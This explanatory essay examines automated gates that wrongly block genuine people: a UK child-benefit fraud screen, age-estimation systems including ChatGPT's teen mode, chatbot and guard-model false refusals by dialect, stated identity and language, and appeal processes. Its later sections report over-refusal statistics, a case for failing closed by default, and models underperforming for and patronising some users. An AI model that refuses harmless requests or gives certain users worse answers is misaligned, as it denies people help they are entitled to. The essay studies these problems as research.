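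The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a rollout that went wrong after a good pilot. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and excluded anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. Those staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The matching also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. Many parents received a form with 73 questions.

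By October 2025, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. The travel records included bookings that people never used. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, published by The Detail, mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also missed the return journeys of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border. HMRC later brought back a simpler payroll check and restored 5,327 payments automatically, but self-employed parents don't appear in payroll records and had to prove their eligibility another way.

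Estimates of the error rate rose as the cases closed. In November 2025 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee put it at 15%, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. By April 2026, HMRC had accepted 59% of the claimants as eligible and classed 38% as ineligible, with the rest undecided.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had left the country. It also stopped paying anyone who did not reply. The published results have no separate category for non-responders, so the 38% presumably includes them, and some may have been eligible parents who never saw the letter or found the form too daunting.

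When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start and gave claimants at least a month to reply before it suspended anything.

### Why operators want to stop the money first

These programmes lose large sums to fraud, some of it organised. DWP lost an estimated £6.8 billion to benefit fraud in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), which bases most of its figures on sampled claims. During the pandemic, Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent unemployment claims and California more than $20 billion, the Detroit Free Press reported in *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*.

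Money stolen by criminal gangs is rarely recovered. Michigan's crackdown had led to 90 convictions and recovered more than $90 million by the end of 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). That is about 1% of the highest estimate of the loss. Because a thief can empty an account in an hour, a review that takes a month does little to prevent the theft.

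How much a quick freeze saves depends on the size of the payment, though. Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child. Paying all 9,010 claimants whom HMRC classed as ineligible for another month, at the rate for one child, would have cost about £1.1 million. HMRC expects to save £60 million from the same cases, so it could have questioned claimants before stopping their payments and kept nearly all of that saving.

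### What a "fraud prevented" figure counts

Operators often defend a screen by the value of the claims it blocked. In the earlier example, if each claim is worth £1,000 and the agency freezes every claim it flags, it can announce that it prevented £28.8 million of fraud, although only £9 million of that is fraud. If the screen got worse and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine claims, the announced figure would rise to £68.4 million, but the screen would still stop £9 million of fraud.

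Thieves seldom appeal when they are blocked, but some legitimate claimants give up too, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show whether a claim was fraudulent. In December 2022, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Those figures don't show how many of the unpaid claims were fraudulent and how many came from unemployed people still waiting for benefits. To find the true error rate, the agency would have to release or fully investigate a random sample of blocked cases.

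It is better to count only the claims that a person has reviewed and rejected, and the totals can be far smaller. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Fraudsters had earlier made around 100,000 claims for advances in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more than the model directly saved, but acknowledges that the department has no random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that the department did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

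## Age checks that treat uncertain adults as children

Asking website visitors for their date of birth does little to verify their age, because a child can type in any date. Half of US states now require stronger age checks for adult content, and more than 30 other countries are introducing checks of some kind, according to the essay *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*. Many services respond by using software that only estimates age. They usually treat anyone who isn't clearly an adult as a child until that person proves otherwise.

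### Estimating age from a face or from habits

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that predicts a person's age from a photo or video frame without trying to identify the person. Developers train it on faces labelled by age, and it responds to features such as skin texture and bone structure. A check usually takes less than a minute.

The other method infers age from how someone uses an account, such as when they are active and what subjects they bring up. Users don't see it running, and its estimate can change months after they sign up. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot on weekday afternoons may use it in much the same way as a pupil.

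### How a safety buffer works

An estimate that is often wrong by two or three years can't separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so services set the pass mark well above the legal age. British shops do the same under Challenge 25, asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol.

The table assumes a legal age of 18 and software whose age estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3 years.

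| Pass mark | 17-year-olds let through | 22-year-olds refused | 30-year-olds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 21 | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 25 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who get through from more than a third to about one in 260, but it also means most 22-year-olds need another way to prove their age.

Suppose the software underestimates one group's ages by two years. At a pass mark of 25, it refuses 95% of the group's 22-year-olds and 16% of its 30-year-olds. The bias makes little difference at 22, because nearly everyone that age needs the fallback anyway, but it more than triples refusals at 30.

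Published tests usually give the mean absolute error, the average size of a mistake, which is smaller than the standard deviation. Rijo reports a mean error of 3.08 years in NIST's tests. If the errors are normal and centred on the true age, the standard deviation is about 3.9 years, and a pass mark of 25 refuses about 10% of 30-year-olds. Treating 3.08 as the standard deviation would put that figure at 5%.

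A service can also set two age thresholds. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British body that ran the trial for the Australian government, gives the example of an adults-only service that admits people who look 21 or older, refuses those who look under 15, and asks everyone in between for further proof. The report states that a buffer makes wrongful refusals inevitable and that services will need other methods to correct them. But some services in the trial did not know how to set a buffer, and some products returned only a yes or no by default.

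### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

NIST's first report on current age-estimation software, published in 2024, covered six algorithms, whose performance varied widely. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* summarises the results as of 15 May 2026. The best algorithm under Challenge 25 let through 1.7% of the people it should have stopped.

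An algorithm from the vendor Entrust wrongly classed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as too young. These rates were the lowest yet for women and the second-lowest for men, so even one of the best products refused men about twice as often as women. Under NIST's definition, this rate depends on both the person's true age and the pass mark. Biometric Update gives neither for these figures, so they can't be compared with the table above.

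Errors are shrinking for people born in some regions. Another vendor, Innovatrics, brought its mean error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST colours a result yellow. It also had low mean errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe.

But the same mean error can have very different effects at a gate. If software underestimated the age of everyone in a group by exactly 3.5 years, a gate with a pass mark of 25 would refuse every 28-year-old and no 30-year-olds. If the software overestimated their ages by 3.5 years, the gate would refuse nobody of either age. If the errors were random but had the same average size, the gate would refuse about a quarter of the 28-year-olds and 13% of the 30-year-olds. A buyer therefore needs to know the direction of a group's errors as well as their size.

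### The Australian trial

Australia's government funded its trial before a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Thirteen vendors of age-estimation software took part, and most of the faces belonged to school students. The table pools results from six vendors at a pass mark of 16, with no buffer. It leaves out two others that consistently performed badly at this age.

| True age | Passed as 16 or over |
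|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

The table implies that the software refused 13.9% of 16-year-olds. The trial's written summary gives 8.5% and does not explain the difference.

Software whose age estimates were right on average would have passed fewer than half of the 15-year-olds, so these products evidently tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. RNZ's *Six months out from social media ban* (2025) had already reported that the tests repeatedly placed children as young as 15 in their 20s and 30s.

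The Age Check Certification Scheme suggests a pass mark of at least 19 for a service with a minimum age of 16. If the estimates follow a normal curve with the spread the trial reports, a service using that mark would refuse roughly half of 16-year-olds and still pass about a third of 15-year-olds. A 16-year-old is also less likely than an adult to have a driving licence or bank card to prove their age instead.

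The trial's documents are inconsistent about differences between groups. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, the main report, gives as a headline finding that systems performed "broadly consistently" across groups, including Indigenous people. Part D reports that some systems were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users and for women and girls near the pass mark, and that training data contained too few Indigenous people. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The newspaper concluded that more children from these groups pass and more people over the age limit are refused.

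### What has come out since the ban began

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Three months later, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed about 1,000 parents and children. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. Among children who still had accounts, 50.2% said this was because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it was because the platform had estimated their age wrongly.

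So the main failure was that many children never faced an age check. The survey can't show how many older users the platforms wrongly refused, because it covered only children under 16 and their parents. The platforms' own totals can't show this either. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts as belonging to under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That total includes any accounts blocked by mistake, just as the "fraud prevented" figures that benefit agencies announce include any mistaken refusals. If 2% of the accounts belonged to people aged 16 or over, Meta wrongly blocked at least 15,000 accounts.

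The regulator anticipated the problem before the ban and advised platforms to make their appeals processes fair, accessible and able to cope with extra demand.

### Disabled faces

Nobody appears to have measured how well age estimation works on disabled people's faces. NIST divides its results by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* argues that the training data either leave out disabled people or do not label them consistently, so developers can't calculate an error rate for them.

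The essay predicts that software will underestimate the age of many adults with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome because of their facial structure, and perhaps also the age of adults with achondroplasia or those whose development was altered by childhood cancer treatment. It also predicts that a 14-year-old with severe acne will be judged older if the software associates rough skin with age. These are plausible guesses, but the essay includes no tests of them.

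If the software always read someone as 12 years too young, that person would not reach a pass mark of 25 until the age of 37. The software may give no estimate at all for other faces. According to the essay, face detection can depend on eyebrows and eyelashes, which people with alopecia may lack. NIST counts such failures separately, but a fail-closed gate refuses these people too.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

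OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals used, which include how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Nerdschalk, a technology site, reports that if the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the teenage protections by default.

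Since August 2026, those protections have formed a separate mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places people in this mode if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The mode reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot must not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and that it reminds users more often to take breaks.

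Being treated as a child by a chatbot is much milder than having a bank account frozen. The person keeps their chatbot account and can still use it to study, write and ask questions. But an adult who uses the chatbot to draft violent or erotic fiction loses a good part of the service.

OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rates there. In March 2026 The Decoder summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The report also said that about 100 million underage users were active each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version.

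A later test suggests that some minors are even less likely to be caught. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage mode over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may lack the long history that the system relies on. But a fail-closed gate should restrict a new account when the user's age is in doubt, so OpenAI seems to apply its default less strictly than Nerdschalk's description implies.

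Age checks do misclassify adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the restricted version in early 2026, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's similar system had wrongly flagged "countless" adults. Neither article gives an error rate. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if about 100 million are minors, every 1% of adults misclassified is roughly nine million people.

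### Why services close by default

OpenAI announced age prediction after lawsuits alleged that chatbots had played a role in teenagers' suicides, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The company acknowledged that the policy compromises adults' privacy and called this "a worthy tradeoff".

The argument for treating uncertain users as children is strong. An adult misclassified as a child loses access to some kinds of content and can usually get it back, but a child misclassified as an adult may discuss suicide or begin a sexual roleplay with a chatbot configured for adults, and some of the possible harm is permanent. The adult also knows about the restriction and has a reason to complain, while the child has a reason to keep quiet. In the Australian survey, 37.1% of the children who still had accounts said they had listed their age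 as 16 or over.

If giving a child the adult version is 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, a service that wants to minimize expected harm should restrict every account with more than a 5% chance of belonging to a child. Anyone who gives more weight to a child's death would set a lower threshold.

Child-safety specialists broadly support treating minors separately. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* calls distinct experiences for minors "the right direction". When OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, its wellbeing advisers reportedly opposed it unanimously, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

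The benefit to a child of being correctly classified depends on how well the restricted mode protects children. After the teenage mode launched, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made in the institute's October tests. That reduces the benefit, but it is mainly a reason to improve the mode.

### The way out is another gate

The case for treating users of uncertain age as children by default also relies on adults being able to lift the restrictions easily. OpenAI sends them to Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

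OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, which suggests that the selfie check is itself a facial age estimate. A young-looking adult could fail it and need the ID check. That check can also fail because of the card, the portrait or the match between faces. Some adults can pass the checks but don't want to take them. TechRadar found that many objected less to the extra step than to handing over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged them.

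In January 2026 OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By late November, its help page said that verification was not available to every account. Adults could still verify at any time if a new prediction had moved them out of the adult version, but others had to check whether their account was eligible. Because of a fault, the mobile app was also showing the verification option to people who could not use it.

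Suppose age prediction wrongly restricts 5% of adults, the selfie check fails 10% of those who try it, and the ID check fails 10% of those who reach it. If everyone tries both and the failures are independent, only 500 in every million adults remain restricted. But the failures are unlikely to be independent for disabled people. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* warns that a liveness check may mistake the blur from a person's tremor for cheating. It also warns that someone with an intellectual disability may need a carer's help to upload an ID, which is awkward when the purpose is to see adult content.

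## Chatbot refusals, dialect and stated identity

Even when a user is known to be an adult, a chatbot may refuse a harmless question, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because it resembles a dangerous one. One false refusal is a minor problem, because the person can rephrase the question. False refusals matter more if a user's dialect, language or stated identity makes them more likely, since the same people will then face them repeatedly. Of these possible causes, dialect has the least evidence.

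### Where a chatbot can refuse

A company can put a guard model in front of its chatbot. This separate classifier reads each message first and either labels it safe or unsafe or estimates the probability that it is harmful. The company chooses which labels or probabilities to block. Guard models learn from labelled examples, so if the labellers mistook a dialect for rudeness, the model can learn the same mistake. It may also have been trained on so little of a dialect or language that its output is close to a guess.

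If the message gets through, the chatbot itself may decline it. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection, then train it on good answers and suitable refusals, often using a reward model, which scores answers as a human rater might. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites evidence of problems at both stages for African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Filters meant to exclude toxic or low-quality text remove a disproportionate amount of it, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Reward models are also about 4% less accurate on it and tend to favour standard English. A chatbot trained this way might refuse speakers of the dialect more often, or it might instead answer them badly or misread their tone.

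Finally, an output filter can check the answer and withhold it. Dialect would affect this check mainly when the answer repeats the user's words or imitates their style. A service can add further restrictions for particular users, as ChatGPT does for those it predicts are under 18.

Users may see much the same apology whichever part of the system blocked their request. A test of a finished chatbot can therefore show that a group gets more refusals without showing which part to repair. To avoid this problem, Haq and Saldías tested openly available models without hidden filters, so their results reflect only what the models learned in training.

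### The older finding about tweets

Concern about dialect began with social media moderation. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined widely used datasets of posts that people had labelled for hate or offence. Posts with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic, and classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the pattern. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American.

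The labellers were part of the problem. They became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this study and several that followed. One found the same racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Another found that a widely used scoring service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, apparently because it scored affectionate mock insults as real ones.

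A third study tested four moderation systems on slurs that a community has reclaimed. The systems correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses, although they handled ordinary friendly swearing almost perfectly. Their training data presumably included plenty of harmless swearing but very few harmless uses of slurs.

Researchers still need to test directly whether chatbots refuse speakers of African American English more often. Findings about systems that judge whether a post is offensive may not carry over, because a chatbot has to judge whether a request is dangerous to answer. A request for a soup recipe, for example, gives it no reason to refuse in any dialect.

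### An experiment with dialects and biographies

Haq and Saldías took 2,219 sentence openings, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. They asked two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete each one in a single sentence.

The instruction came in six versions. In three, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. Two had no biography but used African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The last was a plain instruction in standard English.

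The experiment produced over 24,000 responses, but Qwen never refused, so every result about refusals comes from Gemma. The table covers 2,201 prompts for each version. A "soft refusal" is an evasion, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| User says he is White | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.5% | 18.8% |
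| African American English, no biography | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías report that dialect reduced refusals to near zero compared with prompts that state an identity. Gemma refused prompts in African American English slightly more often than the plain instruction, 119 times compared with 100. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the experiment shows no clear penalty or advantage for this dialect.

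Singlish lowered the rate from 4.5% to 0.8%. But the study used only one sentence for each dialect, so it can't separate the effect of Singlish from that of the particular sentence. The sentences were also synthetic, drafted by the researchers with help from a language model and checked against linguists' descriptions. Only the instruction was in dialect (for example, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), while the Wikipedia text after it stayed in standard English. Few real users are likely to mix the two this way.

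Adding a biography affected Gemma's refusals more than changing the race it mentioned. Refusals rose by 16 points when the user said he was White, and by another 8 when he said he was Black instead. Unlike the plain instruction, the biographies also mentioned a job and included the words "I need help with this". That plea is unlikely to explain the rise by itself, since both dialect sentences contain a similar one. Gemma refused the Singaporean user slightly less often than the White user, so it did not refuse every minority user more often.

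About 98% of the refusals were soft, and asking for the full prompt is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías reject incomplete fragments as the explanation because the fragments were the same in every version. Gemma completed 706 of them under some instructions but not others. This is good evidence that the biography changed Gemma's behaviour, but not that a safety rule was responsible. Gemma may simply treat a message that opens with a man's job and a plea for help as the start of a longer request.

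The safety explanation has some support, since prompts about politics and religion drew more refusals than prompts about gender. But only 38 refusals in the whole experiment were outright, and the White biography drew the most (15, compared with 7 for the Black one).

Whatever the cause, the Black user would have had to ask again more often. One more message would probably fix each case, so this is an inconvenience rather than a lockout, but it could persist. Haq and Saldías say they put the biographies in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. Some chatbots store facts about users in a similar way, so a person who mentioned their race once could get more evasions for months without knowing why.

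Two small models, Gemma and Qwen, gave completely different results. A stated identity clearly affected whether one of them answered, but companies' larger chatbots might behave like either.

### Other tests of dialect and background

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same meaning. When asked to rate the tweets one at a time, Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of those in African American English and 39% of the standard versions. When given both versions together, it refused 11% of the pairs. The other two models almost never refused.

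The three-point gap is weak evidence that the dialect's speakers get more refusals. If each rate is based on one result per tweet, the gap is at the edge of what chance could produce. The requests also came from a researcher who wanted a judgement about somebody else's tweet. Llama usually cited rules against profiling or judging people, which is a sensible reason not to rate a stranger's laziness, whatever dialect the stranger writes in.

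Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. Its refusal rate fell to 5.5% for African American English and 2.9% for standard English. The gap between the two rates shrank slightly, but Llama went from being 8% more likely to refuse a tweet in the dialect to nearly twice as likely.

The ratings are more worrying. When DeepSeek-V3 compared the two versions side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, it gave the standard tweets an average of 2.9 for intelligence and 1.8 for incoherence, and the African American English versions 2.3 and 3.2. An employer who used such a model to rank written applications could disadvantage speakers of the dialect even if the model never refused anything.

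The main study of other kinds of background is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), who put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education, poor English or an origin outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users and patronised them more often.

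This too is evidence about stated identity, since a biography saying that someone "speaks poor English" is different from a question full of a learner's mistakes. Those mistakes could have a larger effect or none. The three models are also several generations old. Still, the two biography studies, which used different tasks and models, both found that what users say about themselves can affect whether they get an answer. The direct tests of African American English have found little or no such effect on refusals.

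### Guard models in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available classifiers that can sit in front of a chatbot: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard. They used published test sentences in eleven languages that native-speaking experts had written or checked.

The harmless test sentences resemble hate speech. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, for example, and others mention a minority or swear in a friendly way. The hateful sentences contain no slurs or swear words, so a system that relies on vocabulary will tend to get both kinds wrong. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the languages. The Hindi is written in Latin letters, like much informal Hindi online.

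| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The default for borderline cases can greatly change how many harmless sentences a filter flags. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Sabadin and colleagues let through. When they failed closed by counting it as unsafe, the smaller version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages, up from 40% to 50%.

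Changing the threshold cannot fix a system whose scores barely separate hateful sentences from harmless ones. The researchers measured this separation by calculating how often a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%, while PolyGuard achieved 87% in English but only 54% in Hindi. If the scores for each kind of sentence are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that misses only 10% of hateful sentences would flag 38% of harmless ones in English and 87% in Hindi.

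Native speakers labelled the Hindi sentences correctly 92% of the time, averaged over the two kinds, so the sentences are not inherently obscure. The five systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. In nine of the eleven languages, a bigger model helped, and the average ranking score rose from 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it did not improve.

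Sabadin and colleagues argue that speakers of some languages suffer both missed hate and false alarms at once, citing PolyGuard's results in Arabic. The evidence is mixed. PolyGuard missed far more hate in Arabic than in most languages, but its false alarms varied between languages no more than chance would produce.

All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations. Their argument that existing tools depend too much on vocabulary suits the company's business. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

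A bigger limitation is that the guard models, which are built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, were used here to moderate hate speech. The harmless sentences were also deliberately difficult. PolyGuard's 61% in English therefore doesn't indicate how often it would block an ordinary user.

The test's closest link to dialect is again the reclaimed slur, which the small Qwen3Guard flagged in 52% of the harmless English examples. Sabadin and colleagues did not run the guard models on everyday requests in African American English. That would be the most useful next test, because guard models do much the same job as the classifiers that mislabelled the tweets.

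### African languages and answers that miss the point

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what guard models do in practice. The team created requests to a chatbot in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. Each scenario was set in a relevant country and had two safe and two unsafe requests, so a system could not succeed by reacting to the topic alone. Native speakers labelled the requests and checked the translations.

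Nearly half of the guard models scored 53% or less on F1, a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set that is half safe and half unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guard models tended to flag safe ones. A Hausa speaker could therefore get too many refusals from one company and too little protection from another, depending on which guard model each uses.

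General-purpose models did better. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model adapted to African languages, scored 91%. The researchers also trained a very small classifier on their own data, and it performed about as well as guard models up to 30 times its size. Poor performance in these languages is partly due to developers' choice of training data.

Azime and colleagues then had another model rate each chatbot answer from 0 to 100 for safety and for quality of language.

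| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

The best model had almost closed the safety gap, although the model that judged it was also from OpenAI and may have scored it too favorably. The weaker models often gave broken, incomplete or irrelevant answers. A simple count may record such an answer to a harmful request as a successful refusal, and the researchers warn that this makes models look safer than they are.

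Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, avoided the problem by counting off-target answers separately. On average, the 16 models they tested refused 78% of harmful requests in English and 63% in African languages. Off-target answers accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6% to 20%, while harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. These figures are approximate, because the AI judge matched the human majority only 65% of the time in a sample that native speakers checked.

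An answer that misses the point of a harmful request does no damage, but the same kind of answer to a harmless question helps the person no more than a refusal would, and may leave them worse off if they do not notice the misunderstanding.

### Training on pairs that share their wording

Developers can try to reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers by showing a model harmful and harmless requests that look alike. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced such pairs in dozens of languages. Their software takes a harmful English request, replaces the dangerous words with a labelled blank, translates the rest, and fills the blank in different ways. A request such as "How can I hide ___ from my family?" could then be about a weapon or a birthday present. A model that refuses because of the phrasing will wrongly refuse the request about the present.

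They first trained four models on suitable answers and refusals, then trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table shows the results on a separate multilingual test.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before | After | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23.2% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
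| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 5.3% | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7% | 19.8% | 21.5% | 2.9% |

All four models became safer, but only the two Apertus models clearly made fewer false refusals. Olmo had refused very few of the harmless requests before, and the training made it refuse about a fifth of them. Llama's false refusals fell from 7.4% to 2.6% on a second set of matched requests but rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on a different benchmark. The researchers judged about a fifth of that benchmark's supposedly harmless requests to be harmful, which would explain some of the rise.

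The study's own labels are open to similar doubt. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some of the false refusals in the table were therefore probably reasonable, and the training may have taught the models to answer a few requests they should have declined.

A model can be safe without frequently refusing harmless requests. Among existing models on the same test, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 27B each answered only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused 32% of the harmless ones and Qwen refused 3.5%.

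### Why missed harm belongs beside false refusals

Language has a clearer effect than dialect, but a count of refusals alone can mislead. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, all three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. A company that published only its false alarms could therefore present Hindi speakers as its best-treated users. The list of offensive words raised no false alarms in Hindi and missed all of the hate, because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the test sentences.

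Reporting only the rate of missed harm would be just as misleading. PolyGuard missed 1% of the hateful English sentences but flagged 61% of the harmless ones.

False refusals and missed abuse can harm the same people. If speakers of a dialect complain about false refusals and the company simply makes its guard model less sensitive to their writing, the model will also catch less of the abuse written in that dialect, much of which may be aimed at its speakers. The company should measure both errors for that group before making such a change. Where the chatbot handles the language poorly, the company should also count the answers that neither refuse nor help.

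## After a refusal: retries, human review and legal rights

A user can usually rephrase a question that a chatbot wrongly refuses, but someone wrongly refused by a bank, an employer or a benefits agency depends on the recovery process the operator has built. That process usually starts with an error message and a retry, followed by a second method, a human reviewer and an appeal. A genuine person can get stuck at any of these steps, and how much the law helps depends on the country, the kind of gate and the reason for the failure.

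### From the error message to the appeal

The error message is often the only explanation a person gets. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, had trouble getting into online exams because anti-cheating software often failed to detect her face. She reported messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). A student who sees "room too dark" can switch on a lamp, which helps if darkness is the problem, but one who sees "face not found" has no indication of what to change.

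Operators have some reason to be vague, since an impostor who learns which test failed can prepare better for the next attempt. But an app can tell people that a picture is blurred or that glare hides part of a card without revealing much about how it detects forgeries.

Retrying does little to help people whose failures have a lasting cause. Operators also limit the number of retries, because each one gives an impostor another chance. If a face matcher accepts one stranger in 10,000, a stranger with ten independent tries has about a one in 1,000 chance of being accepted. A genuine user may reach the limit before working out what is wrong.

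A second method helps only if it avoids the cause of the first failure. A video call with an employee replaces the software but needs the same camera and the same internet connection. A code sent by post works without a camera but needs a stable address, which a homeless person may not have.

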